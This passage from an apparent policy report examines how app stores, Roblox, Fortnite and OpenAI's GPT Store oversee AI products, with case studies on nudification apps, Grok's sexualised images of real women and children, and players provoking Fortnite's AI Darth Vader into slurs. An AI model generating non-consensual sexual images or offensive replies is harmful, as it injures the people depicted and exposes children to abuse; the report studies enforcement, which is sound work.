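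She would also need to know which app made the image, because Apple rejects notices without a link to its store. A fake nude in a group chat doesn't usually come with the name of the app. A visible mark naming the app would help, but the developers who most want to avoid being reported would leave it out.

Reports from victims could still make a large difference. Suppose that 5% of the people in the 1,000 daily images find out, 10% of those can identify the app, 20% of those report it, and the store handles half of the reports. That would produce one handled report every two days, a hundred times as many as the app's users produce. These percentages are guesses, and identifying the app is probably the hardest step. Schools and police may be better able to identify it because they can ask the person who made the image.

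Because anyone can file a report, people can also do so in bad faith. PPC Land reports that Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram from its store in August 2026 after someone planted illegal content on Telegram and reported it anonymously. A rival or prankster could similarly target an AI app that follows the rules, for instance by submitting an image that a different app had made.

A store can limit this risk by testing a reported app and removing it only if the test confirms the complaint. One test is usually enough to expose a nudification app, so the victim would need to give the store only the app's name and would not have to send anyone the image.

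## Platforms that also run the AI: game worlds and chatbot stores

Apple usually learns what a chatbot inside an app told a user only if somebody complains. Roblox runs its games on its own servers, so it can check each message before anyone sees it, keep logs, change a safeguard in every game at once and switch a feature off.

A platform has more of this control when it supplies the AI model itself, because the whole exchange passes through its systems. If a game's creator connects an outside model, the platform can still filter the text that enters and leaves the game, but it can't alter the model or stop the supplier from replacing it.

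### Roblox

Roblox gives creators a tool called TextGenerator, which connects a game's characters to a language model that Roblox supplies. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game, for example, can answer a player who asks where to find a sword. Roblox's sample code shows how the creator can write the character's hidden instructions and limit the length of its replies. According to Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*, the company moderates both the player's question and the model's answer, and players never see content that it identifies as breaking the rules. Creators can also turn written dialogue into speech with a separate tool, described in Roblox's *Generative AI*.

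Roblox instructs its model to keep replies suitable for all ages, even in games for older players, though the model can generate weapons in games rated for mild violence or higher. A creator who wants darker dialogue has to use an outside model. Roblox makes the creator responsible for what that model produces and requires its text to pass through Roblox's chat system. The strict default protects children, but it may also lead creators of the riskiest games to use outside models, which Roblox has less control over.

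Roblox can also judge creators more fairly than Apple can. In its *Text Generation API Beta*, Roblox says it will evaluate games on their design and hidden instructions, not on individual replies that creators can't control. If a character makes a sexual remark, Roblox's staff can check whether the creator asked for one, whereas Apple's staff have to infer a developer's intent from the app's behavior. Roblox also doesn't punish players when an innocent question produces a prohibited answer.

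The rules are stricter for long conversations. Creators must declare any feature that lets players trigger a response from an AI model, and games with "extended" AI interactions must carry a Restricted label, which makes them inaccessible to users under 18. An interaction is extended in either of two cases:

- The game's main purpose is continuous conversation with an AI character, without a time limit.
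- The AI remembers a player's earlier conversations when the player returns.

The second test would cover a character that remembers players the next day, even if they can talk to it for only a few minutes at a time. This is a sensible way to address companions that drift into romance over weeks, because it restricts the memory that lets a relationship build up. A game that limited each conversation to an hour and then erased it might fall outside both tests, although a chatbot can say something harmful within an hour.

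When Roblox launched its text tool, it allowed text-generation models only in games with a Moderate or Restricted label, according to Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API*. It now allows short exchanges with AI characters in games for all ages and applies the age limit only to extended ones. Players must see a notice throughout a session that they are talking to an AI, and the AI must encourage anyone who mentions self-harm to seek support.

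Roblox doesn't appear to publish how many AI replies it blocks, how many prohibited ones get through or how many creators it has penalised for breaking these rules. The public record on child safety mostly concerns contact between people. Roblox introduced age-gated accounts worldwide in June 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). Two months later, Australia's online safety regulator found that adults could still contact children after years of promises to prevent it (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). That finding doesn't directly concern AI characters, but it is a reason to doubt that a company that hosts everything will also enforce its rules well.

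### Fortnite's Darth Vader

On 16 May 2025, Epic added a conversational Darth Vader to Fortnite. Epic was both the platform and the developer, so it had about as much control as a platform can have. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* describes how Vader generated replies to nearby players' speech and text. Google's Gemini and the voice company ElevenLabs supplied the technology, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. The voice imitated the late actor James Earl Jones, whose family supported the project, according to The Walt Disney Company.

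Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* reports that players got the character to swear within an hour of its launch. One streamer put an expletive into a question about food. Vader repeated the question with the expletive, then scolded the streamer for vulgarity. In another clip, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*.

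*Predictably, Fortnite's AI Darth Vader is already swearing* (Wutz, 2025) was published by 10:29 am Eastern time. At 11:19, Epic announced a hotfix, a quick change to a live game, and said it had made the change "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". That could be true even though the announcement came at least 50 minutes after the article, since Epic may have fixed Vader before announcing it.

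Epic added that this "shouldn't happen again", but swearing was only one of the problems. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes clips in which Vader made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people and mentioned pornography. Epic made another fix after Vader gave a reply that the company traced to a player's prompt about carcinogens. Dark Horizons cites a list of other remarks Vader allegedly made on the first day, including threats, comments on a female character's body and insults about languages other than English.

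Epic's fix was impressively fast by the standards of app stores, which in 2026 typically removed apps only after someone gave them a list. Epic changed one central system, and players didn't have to install anything. But a lot of harm can happen before even a fast fix. If 100,000 players each got a reply every 30 seconds and one reply in 10,000 was offensive (these numbers are invented), Vader would have made 600 offensive remarks in half an hour.

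Epic had also learned of the problem in public. Players posted clips because a swearing Darth Vader is funny, and Epic had strong reason to act quickly because the character was famous and Disney's name was attached. Players are unlikely to post clips of a character quietly encouraging a lonely teenager to stay up all night talking. The first failure was also easy to foresee. A tester who swore at Vader a few times before release would probably have found it, so Epic's live control partly made up for weak testing.

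Epic already had some protections in place. Players under 13, or under the age of digital consent in their country, needed a parent's permission, according to Epicflix's *AI-Powered Darth Vader in Fortnite Sparks Controversy with Inappropriate Responses*. Players could report a remark through Vader's entry in the voice chat menu, and parents could switch off AI conversation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint over the use of AI for the role.

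In June 2025, Epic announced a tool for Fortnite creators to build their own AI characters. These are harder for Epic to control than Vader. Epic can change a shared model or filter for all of them at once, but it can't give every obscure creator's character the attention it gave Vader that morning.

### Consoles and phones

Fortnite and Roblox also run on consoles, whose makers test games before release in a process called certification. Microsoft publishes its Xbox Requirements, which include respecting an account's settings for communicating with other players and seeing what they create. These settings were designed for contact between people, and it's unclear how they should apply to an AI character. Epic used a separate switch for Vader. Sony and Nintendo share their certification rules with developers under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't tell what either company requires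 for live-generated content. Like app review, certification examines a version of the game and not the conversations that follow.

Phone makers can get some of a host's control by building a model into the operating system. Since 2025, Apple has let developers use the language model on recent iPhones through its Foundation Models framework. Apple's safeguards check the prompt and the reply, and the app receives an error if they block something. This gives small studios a filter they don't have to build or pay for. Google offers a similar on-device model, Gemini Nano, on some Android phones.

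Since these models run on the phone, Apple and Google can supply a safeguard without reading the conversation, but they can't look through logs to find out what went wrong. Users may also have to update their phones to get a new version of the model, whereas Epic changed Vader for everyone that morning. Developers don't have to use the built-in model, and someone making a nudification app would choose a different one.

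### OpenAI's store of custom chatbots

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have configured with instructions, files and tools. OpenAI supplies the model, runs the conversations and operates the store. When it opened the store in January 2024, it promised human and automated review as well as user reports, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. Builders can't read users' conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, so OpenAI is the only company that can monitor those conversations.

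Prohibited GPTs appeared anyway. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found chatbots openly offering themselves as romantic partners, which OpenAI had banned. Three more audits followed:

| Audit | GPTs examined | Evidence used | Share judged to break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found with 10,000 common English words | Name, description and suggested prompts | 0.27% |
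| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 on romance, cybersecurity and academic work | Replies to five prohibited requests | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 on medicine, mostly the most popular | Name, description and suggested prompts | 49.8% |

These percentages differ so much because the audits measured different things. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) tracked the store for eight months in 2024 and found 2,051 GPTs whose listings showed a violation. It excluded health advice because OpenAI's rules on it had become unclear. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) included health advice, so many of the medical GPTs it flagged would not have counted in the earlier study. It used an AI model to score each listing for risk and set the cut-off by sorting the scores into two clusters. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the results, but OpenAI might choose a different cut-off.

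*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how GPTs behave because it tested their replies. Each GPT received five plain requests tailored to its description, and an AI judge compared the replies with a detailed version of OpenAI's policy. The judge agreed with a human on 39 of the 40 replies checked. The study found that 58.7% of GPTs failed, meaning that at least one of their replies broke the rules. The share of replies that broke the rules could be much lower, since a GPT that broke them on only 16% of such requests would still have a 58% chance of failing.

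The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Many of the romantic GPTs advertised the prohibited service, so OpenAI could have found most of them without hidden logs. The academic failures were less obvious. For example, one popular GPT meant to search and summarise documents wrote a complete university essay on request.

Most of the failures came from OpenAI's own model. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 688 of the tests on ordinary GPT-4, without the builders' instructions. In that group, 382 GPTs had failed, and GPT-4 failed on the same requests in 348 of those cases (91%). OpenAI was therefore holding builders to rules that its own model didn't reliably follow. The comparison is less informative for romance, because OpenAI's rule prohibits GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, and a general chatbot that goes along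 with one romantic request isn't dedicated to it. For essays and surveillance tools, the most effective fix would be to change the model, which only OpenAI can do.

The audit's cost suggests that OpenAI could have done much more testing. Writing the requests and judging the replies cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. At that rate, testing all 755,297 GPTs in the larger study would have cost about $9,700, plus the cost of generating their replies and having staff check the failures. OpenAI runs all of these GPTs on its own computers, so it has much weaker grounds for objecting to thorough testing than app stores, which can reasonably object that testing remote chatbots is slow and expensive.

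OpenAI acted on some reports. Shen and colleagues sent it a list of 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later, though five builders then recreated theirs. When Rodriguez and colleagues reported hundreds of GPTs, OpenAI thanked them and asked them to report each one through a public form, which was impractical for that many. Only seven had disappeared after two weeks. OpenAI may have considered GPTs for fraud and malware more urgent than those for homework and romance, but it already had the researchers' evidence and could have checked it without the form.

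User ratings could not replace testing. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked each medical GPT the same clinical question five times and scored the answers for accuracy. Among the 1,000 most popular, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with reviews. About a quarter of all the GPTs scored 0.8 or lower out of 1, including five that scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, though declining was arguably the safest response in the study.

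OpenAI's control is also incomplete when a GPT calls an outside service. OpenAI says it doesn't audit or control how these services use or store data. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 connections to such services and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed what data they collected. In the study by Shen and colleagues, misused GPTs that called outside services answered requests about illegal activity more often than those without tools.

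### From GPTs to plugins

OpenAI's review of GPTs does not seem to have become stricter over time. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* said only that a GPT "may be checked automatically" before publication, and that builders could edit it afterwards and update the live version. Human reviewers may still have been involved, but OpenAI no longer mentioned them there.

OpenAI is closing the system. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs in affected business workspaces. OpenAI is replacing GPTs with plugins, which combine instructions and files with connections to other companies' software.

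The rules for plugins are stricter in several ways. Developers must verify their identity, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require plugins to suit users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI also checks plugins after approval. According to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, it regularly compares each plugin's list of functions with the published version and holds back new or changed functions until they pass automated checks. Apple and Google could use this kind of repeat check for remote AI systems.

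OpenAI checks the definitions of a plugin's functions but keeps no copy of the developer's server. If a recipe plugin has an approved function called "search", its developer can change what the search returns, and users will get the new results without another review. OpenAI's move from GPTs to plugins lets outside developers run more of the software, so OpenAI now has some of Apple's difficulty in overseeing software that runs elsewhere. But OpenAI still runs the model that processes those results, so it can filter the model's replies to the user.

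### What the control costs

A platform that filters every message has to process every message. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes automated systems and human reviewers that monitor activity on its services. When someone asks a medical GPT about a symptom, the GPT's builder can't see the conversation, but OpenAI may be able to. This access matters more as people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Stored logs about sex, illness and suicide are a tempting target for hackers and litigants.

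Epic limited this intrusion with Vader. According to Epicflix's summary of Epic's FAQ, the company reviewed only Vader's replies and didn't store players' speech or transcripts of it. Reviewing replies alone is enough to find a swear word, but it is less useful when a reply's meaning depends on the question, as with the prompt about carcinogens, or when a player tells a character about self-harm. A platform can reduce the conflict by having software check both sides of a conversation as it happens and keeping only the exchanges the software flags.

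Hosting also gives the platform more power over the people who build on it. A developer whom Apple expels can still offer the same app on a website, but a GPT works only inside ChatGPT, so its builder can move only the instructions and files. As of October 2026, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access problems in the forced move to plugins had 44 replies, and another thread was a complaint about lost control and customization. OpenAI may have good reasons for the change, but a builder who disagrees has little bargaining power.

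The third drawback is that one mistake can affect many products at once. When a model becomes unavailable, OpenAI automatically moves the GPTs that use it to a similar current model. If the new model were worse at refusing a certain request, thousands of GPTs could acquire that weakness on the same day, without their builders changing anything. Developers who ran their own filters would make more mistakes in total, but they would be less likely to all make the same one.

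A shared filter can also be weak for a whole group of users. Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but lacks effective tools for Arabic. Roblox has turned chat off entirely in the United Arab Emirates. These findings concern messages between people, but text from outside AI models must pass through the same chat system, so the Arabic filter may be no better at screening an AI character's replies.

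A platform can contain such failures by trying each new model or filter on a small share of games first, testing it in every language it serves, and keeping the old version ready to restore. A platform can change a safeguard for everyone quickly, as Epic did with its half-hour fix, so a bad change would spread just as quickly.

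## What the platforms gain and lose by enforcing

Epic had strong reasons to correct its Darth Vader quickly. An app store that finds a prohibited app has more mixed motives. If the store removes the app, it loses its commission and perhaps some advertising revenue, in addition to the staff time spent finding and testing the app. If it keeps the app, it risks lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from governments or business partners.

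### Commission and advertising

The 64 products in the January 2026 survey had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, according to figures that the Tech Transparency Project took from the analytics firm AppMagic. App stores have usually taken between 15% and 30% of such revenue, so their share would be between

$117 million × 0.15 = $17.6 million and $117 million × 0.30 = $35.1 million.

The group doesn't say whether AppMagic had already subtracted the commission. If it had, the stores' share would be about $21 million to $50 million.

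Either way, two very large companies earned this money over several years. Google Play's revenue was $11.2 billion in 2019, according to court papers in a lawsuit by US states. If Google had collected the whole $35 million in one year, it would have added about 0.3% to that. Apple doesn't publish its store's income, but its services business, which includes the store, had sales of about $109 billion in the year to September 2025.

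Commission does not explain well why these apps stayed up. One of them had more than half a million downloads but only $50,000 in revenue, which would have brought the stores at most $15,000. If a scandal over that app would cost a store $10 million (an invented figure), even a 0.15% chance of one would cancel out the commission.

The Tech Transparency Project's October report gives a much larger sum, finding that the 135 apps its teenage test accounts could reach had earned $3.9 billion worldwide. This is the apps' total revenue, including purchases unrelated to nudification, such as ordinary photo editing. At the same rates, the stores' share would be roughly $585 million to $1.2 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, a campaigner's opinion piece (Sherman, 2026), wrongly reports the full $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google themselves made from nudification apps.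 The apps averaged $29 million each, compared with $1.8 million in January, partly because some are popular general-purpose editors.

Apple and Google would keep some of that commission if they enforced their rules. If a popular photo editor starts blocking nude images and its other customers stay, the store keeps nearly all of its commission from that app. The store loses the full commission only when it removes the app or when the app has no other use. Stores therefore have a financial reason to ask large photo-editing apps to fix the problem rather than remove them, but very little reason to protect small apps that people use mainly for nudification.

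Stores can also earn money from advertising, including by apps that sell nothing through the store. Advertisements for nudification apps turned up in the April searches, and both stores also showed some to the 13-year-old's accounts in October. There are no public figures for this income. The Tech Transparency Project asked both companies in April what they do with revenue from apps that break their rules, and neither answered. Giving that money away would cost them little and would answer the charge that they profit from abuse.

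### What checking costs

Testing the most obvious apps is cheap. Repeating the face-swap audit every month would cost $12,700 a year, less than 0.1% of the lower commission estimate for the January apps.

Testing every product is hard to justify financially, especially for a store with many products that hardly anyone buys. GamesRadar+ cites a count of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons that reached Steam in one month of 2026. Only about 17% of them ever had more than ten players at once. Valve's submission fee has long been $100 per game, which would pay for two hours of testing at $50 an hour. If a game then sells 20 copies at $5, a 30% commission adds $30. A careful test of live-generated dialogue could easily cost more than Valve ever earns from such a game. User reports also work worst for obscure games, so these games may get little checking of any kind.

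### Grok on X and in the app stores

The best-documented dispute over enforcement involved Grok, a chatbot too prominent to overlook. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and also owned the social network X at the time. People could use Grok in its own app, on its website or through its account on X, where it publicly posted the images it made.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

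Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexualised:

| Source | Material examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |

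The last row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. It also didn't look at users' prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total includes some pictures of people who don't exist. But none of these counts includes images that people made privately in the Grok app.

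Some early coverage left unclear who was speaking for the company. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot can generate an apology without anyone at the company having investigated.

On 8 January X restricted image generation through its Grok account to paying users. That month, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to take down X and Grok, arguing that inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads (*Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office). On 14 January, 28 campaign groups made the same demand of Apple in a letter (UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026). They said that the paywall merely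 monetised the abuse and that Apple was profiting from it. The same day, X announced that its Grok account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that this restriction did not cover Grok's app or website.

Apple said nothing in public. Its role became known in April, when NBC News obtained its letter to the senators. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple had contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It found both X and Grok in violation and demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected a first update because the changes were too small. It then decided that X had "substantially resolved" its violations but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok. It approved a later version after more changes.

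Apple's leverage over xAI was the threat to remove Grok from the App Store. Rejecting the updates did not by itself stop the sexualized images, because xAI's servers generated them and the existing app stayed available. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple the instigator of xAI's changes, which goes further than the evidence. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had also started investigations, and xAI may have acted mainly because of them. Apple hasn't published the dates of its warnings, so outsiders can't match them to particular changes. Even less is known about what Google did.

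The changes helped but did not end the problem. In April the Tech Transparency Project asked Grok's iPhone and Android apps to undress women in photos, and both refused. The same month, NBC News documented dozens of sexualised images that Grok had made of people without their consent, though far fewer than in January. These findings are compatible because the Tech Transparency Project made plain requests, while NBC looked at what determined users had produced. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. X says that it prohibits such images and monitors for misuse. Sherman reports that Apple and Google were still offering Grok in December 2026.

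### Does size protect an app?

In late January, Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen nudification apps but kept X and Grok in their stores, which gave critics an obvious comparison. Engadget contrasted the treatment of X and Grok with that of "similar" apps from other developers. But Apple didn't remove every small developer's app. It warned some that they risked removal if they didn't fix the violations, which is roughly how it treated xAI.

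Other cases suggest that a large audience is not enough to protect an app from removal. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, after journalists reported that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Talkie and its Chinese version had brought in over 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

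| Product | Reach | Problem | Apple's first known sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 apps in the January survey | Varied widely | Fake sexual images | Removed 28 and warned other developers |
| X and Grok | Hundreds of millions of people on X | Fake sexual images | Demanded a plan and rejected updates |
| Talkie | 11 million a month | Sexual content | Removed it worldwide |
| Telegram, August 2026 | About a billion people | Illegal content that someone had planted | Removed it briefly |
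| Fortnite, 2020 | Hundreds of millions of accounts | Epic's own payment system | Removed it the same day |

Telegram and Fortnite are the strongest counterexamples. Apple may have acted quickly against Fortnite because Epic had bypassed Apple's commission, but the violation was also unusually easy to prove. Apple's reviewers only had to see the payment button, whereas with xAI they had to judge whether the new filters were good enough.

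Apple removed Talkie over sexual content concerns, but Google kept it, at least at first. The app was still on Google Play on 24 November, with more than 50 million downloads, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). So an app's size can't fully explain how stores treat it, even when they face the same complaint.

Political influence is harder to rule out as a reason the stores kept Grok. Musk is far more powerful in Washington than MiniMax, and his companies had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok. Removing Grok would have given them a new argument. The senators also contrasted the stores' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators belong to the opposing party,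 but if their account is right, political pressure can lead stores to remove lawful apps as well as to keep harmful ones.

Apple may also have had an innocent reason for not removing X. It normally asks apps with user-generated content for a moderation plan first. X also has many uses besides making fake nudes, and removing it would have cut off people who had never used Grok's image tools. That argument is weaker for the separate Grok app, though Grok also answers questions and writes code.

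Large apps might get gentler treatment even if politics played no part in a store's decisions. UltraViolet estimated that X had at least one million paying subscribers. If each of them paid $8 a month through an app store, the commission would be $14 million to $29 million a year, nearly as much as all the January apps had ever produced. The true figure could be lower, because many people subscribe on the web. Apple would probably worry more about angry users than about the lost commission.

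These cases are too few to settle the question. A proper test would compare apps that broke the same rule at similar rates, measuring how many days passed before the store warned each developer or removed its app. Apple and Google have the records to do this.

### When payment companies object

Game stores have moved much faster when payment processors pressured them. The clearest case, in July 2025, concerned adult games, most of which did not involve AI.

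Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had objected to a game about sexual violence on Steam and itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers. On 11 July it published a letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. Steam had a new rule four days later, and itch.io hid all its adult games from search on 23 July, according to 404 Media. The co-signing organisations didn't answer the outlet's questions about whether they had tried to verify the letter's accusations.

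Steam's new rule bans content that may violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks, or of internet providers, particularly "certain kinds of adult only content". A developer can't tell from this which content is forbidden. Windows Central's *Steam takes down tons of porn games* reports Valve's explanation that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other games too.

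The risk of losing a payment company explains how quickly stores remove disputed games. Suppose that these games bring in 1% of a store's sales and that one payment company handles half of all sales. If keeping the games creates more than a 2% chance of losing that company and the sales it handles, removing them is more profitable. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the games are legal or harmful.

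Valve told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had gone through processors and banks. When Valve described its policy of trying to distribute legal games, the processors rejected it, citing a Mastercard rule. The rule covers transactions that might damage Mastercard's reputation as well as illegal ones, so proving that a game was lawful would not have been enough to satisfy it.

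itch.io had even less bargaining power. In itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the company apologised for the sudden change and described the scrutiny from its payment processors. It also said that it was small compared with Steam and had limited ability to "push back", in a passage quoted by Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*. Losing PayPal or Stripe, it explained, would affect every creator's ability to do business.

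To deal with a limited set of objectionable games, itch.io hid everything its creators had marked as adult, a clear case of over-removal. On 31 July it announced that it was restoring some of this material to search. At least one report also exaggerated the damage. PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games after becoming the latest target* originally listed the award-winning *Consume Me* among the affected games, but itch.io's founder later said that the game had been missing from search since 2018 for a different reason.

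The same tactic would be harder to use against nudification apps on phones. When someone buys a subscription through Apple, the card company sees a payment to Apple and may not know which app it was for. It could threaten to cut off Apple's whole store, but the threat would be hard to believe because the card company would also lose a lot of business. Payment companies have more leverage over the websites where operators of these apps also sell their tools.

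### Reputation and rival stores

The commission figures leave out a commercial reason for Apple to keep its store safe. Apple sells iPhones partly on the promise that its store is safer than the open web, and it has used the same argument in court to defend its control over apps. If parents stopped believing this, Apple could lose sales worth far more than the commission on a few dozen apps.

Much enforcement follows press enquiries, perhaps because only failures that people hear about can damage a platform's reputation. Apple removed Talkie after journalists asked it for comment. It announced its October rule changes three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked about its teenage test accounts. Apple may well have started drafting the changes before the enquiry, since three days is a short time to write rules for millions of developers, but the enquiry could have affected when it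 published them.

The private threat to xAI did little to improve Apple's reputation at the time. It let Apple avoid a public fight with Musk, but customers saw only that Grok was still available, and other developers did not learn that weak image filters could get their apps removed from the store.

Rival stores limit how strict a platform can be. A developer who finds one game store's AI rules too burdensome can publish in another, and Tim Sweeney has made his opposition to AI labels part of Epic's appeal to developers. On Android, people can install apps without using Google Play. Competition could also push stores to be stricter, if parents chose a phone or console for its safety. That pressure would work less well against fake nudes, because the person in the picture may never have used the store.

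Critics of the stores' market power worry that stores can use safety as a pretext for disadvantaging competitors. Some rules justify this worry more than others. A ban on nudification apps gives Apple and Google no obvious advantage over honest competitors. Requiring every AI app to use the store's own model or filter might prevent more harm, but it would also make developers depend on a company that competes with them. A store could avoid this dependence by setting a maximum violation rate and letting developers choose how to stay below it.

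The removal of immigration apps raises a concern unrelated to commercial advantage. A government that can't lawfully ban an app may still persuade two companies to drop it, and most phone users would then have no easy way to get it. Getting the stores to remove harmful apps faster could also make it easier for governments to do this, unless the stores must give reasons and hear appeals.

### When liability improves screening

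In *Holding Platforms Liable*, the economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier study when a platform should be liable for harm done by the firms it hosts. In their model, a platform connects users with both safe and harmful firms. If the firms can pay for all the harm they cause, platform liability is unnecessary, because the harmful ones already have a reason to stop or leave. If they can't, making the platform pay some or all of the rest encourages it to screen more carefully and to charge prices that discourage harmful firms from joining.

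Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disposable nudification app does $200,000 of harm a year to the people in its pictures, its developer has only $20,000 to compensate them, and the store earns $10,000 in commission. Testing a photo app costs the store $20, and one in 100 fails the test, so finding a harmful app costs $2,000 on average. Finding and removing this one would therefore cost the store $12,000 in testing and lost commission, and prevent $200,000 of harm. Without liability or a reputation to protect, the store has no financial reason to do so.

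Suppose the store must pay the $180,000 that the developer can't. If victims recover it 10% of the time, the store's expected cost is $18,000, and testing is worthwhile. If they recover it only 5% of the time, the expected cost falls to $9,000 and the store is better off not testing. The break-even point is about 6.7%. Liability may therefore give the store little reason to test if, as often happens, the woman in a fake nude can't find out which app made it.

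Liability can also make a store remove too much. Suppose a test is inconclusive and the store thinks there is a 10% chance that the app is harmful. With the same 10% recovery rate, its expected liability is $1,800. The store would keep an app that earns it $10,000 in commission and remove one that earns it $1,000, even if the smaller app is probably harmless and its users value it at $50,000. The store ignores most of that value because it receives only a commission. A rule that applied equally to all developers would therefore still fall hardest on small ones.

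This is one reason full liability isn't always best. In Hua and Spier's model, partial liability may be best, depending on how strongly platforms compete and whether the harm falls on customers or on bystanders, who can't protect themselves by choosing another platform.

Another option is to make a store liable only if it failed to test apps reasonably. An app that passed the test would then create little legal risk, so the store would have less reason to remove it as a precaution. The law would need to define a reasonable test and protect stores that find violations by testing. Without that protection, stores might avoid looking for violations, as Arlen's work on companies that monitor their own staff suggests.

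A store could also charge developers of risky apps more, for example by requiring a refundable $20,000 deposit from those whose apps alter photos of people. An operator with 100 disposable accounts would have to put up $2 million and could lose it. But a student with a harmless photo filter might not be able to afford the deposit, so the store would need a cheaper option for developers who agree to closer testing.

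## Legal duties placed on the platforms

Most laws on app stores require a store to act when someone reports an illegal app, to question developers before listing a product, to check users' ages, or to assess its own risks every year. They do not make the store liable for everything an app does. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks many attempts to require more.

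### Section 230 and in-app payments

Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It overrides conflicting state laws but has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a store takes little legal risk by removing a harmful app.

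A woman who discovers which app made a fake nude of her can sue the developer, but she may not be able to find the developer or collect any money. If she sues Apple for offering the app, Apple can argue that it was publishing information provided by the developer. Courts have often accepted this argument from app stores, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

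It is less clear whether Section 230 also protects a store when it processes payments. The leading case concerns "social casino" apps, where players buy virtual chips they can't cash out. Players sued Apple, Google and Meta, alleging that the games broke state gambling laws and that the companies took a share of the money. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila ruled that Section 230 protects the companies when they host or distribute the games but not when they process the payments, as MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reports. The case doesn't involve AI, but many nudification apps also sell subscriptions through the stores.

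In its appeal, Apple (2026) argues that taking payment is part of publishing, since a traditional publisher also collects the customer's money, takes a cut and passes the rest to the author. It also argues that if selling chips is illegal, it is only because of what the chips do inside a game, so Apple would have to monitor games to know which payments to refuse. Finally, Apple says that it gives every developer the same neutral payment tools, and that the plaintiffs accept its right to process payments for newspaper subscriptions in the same way.

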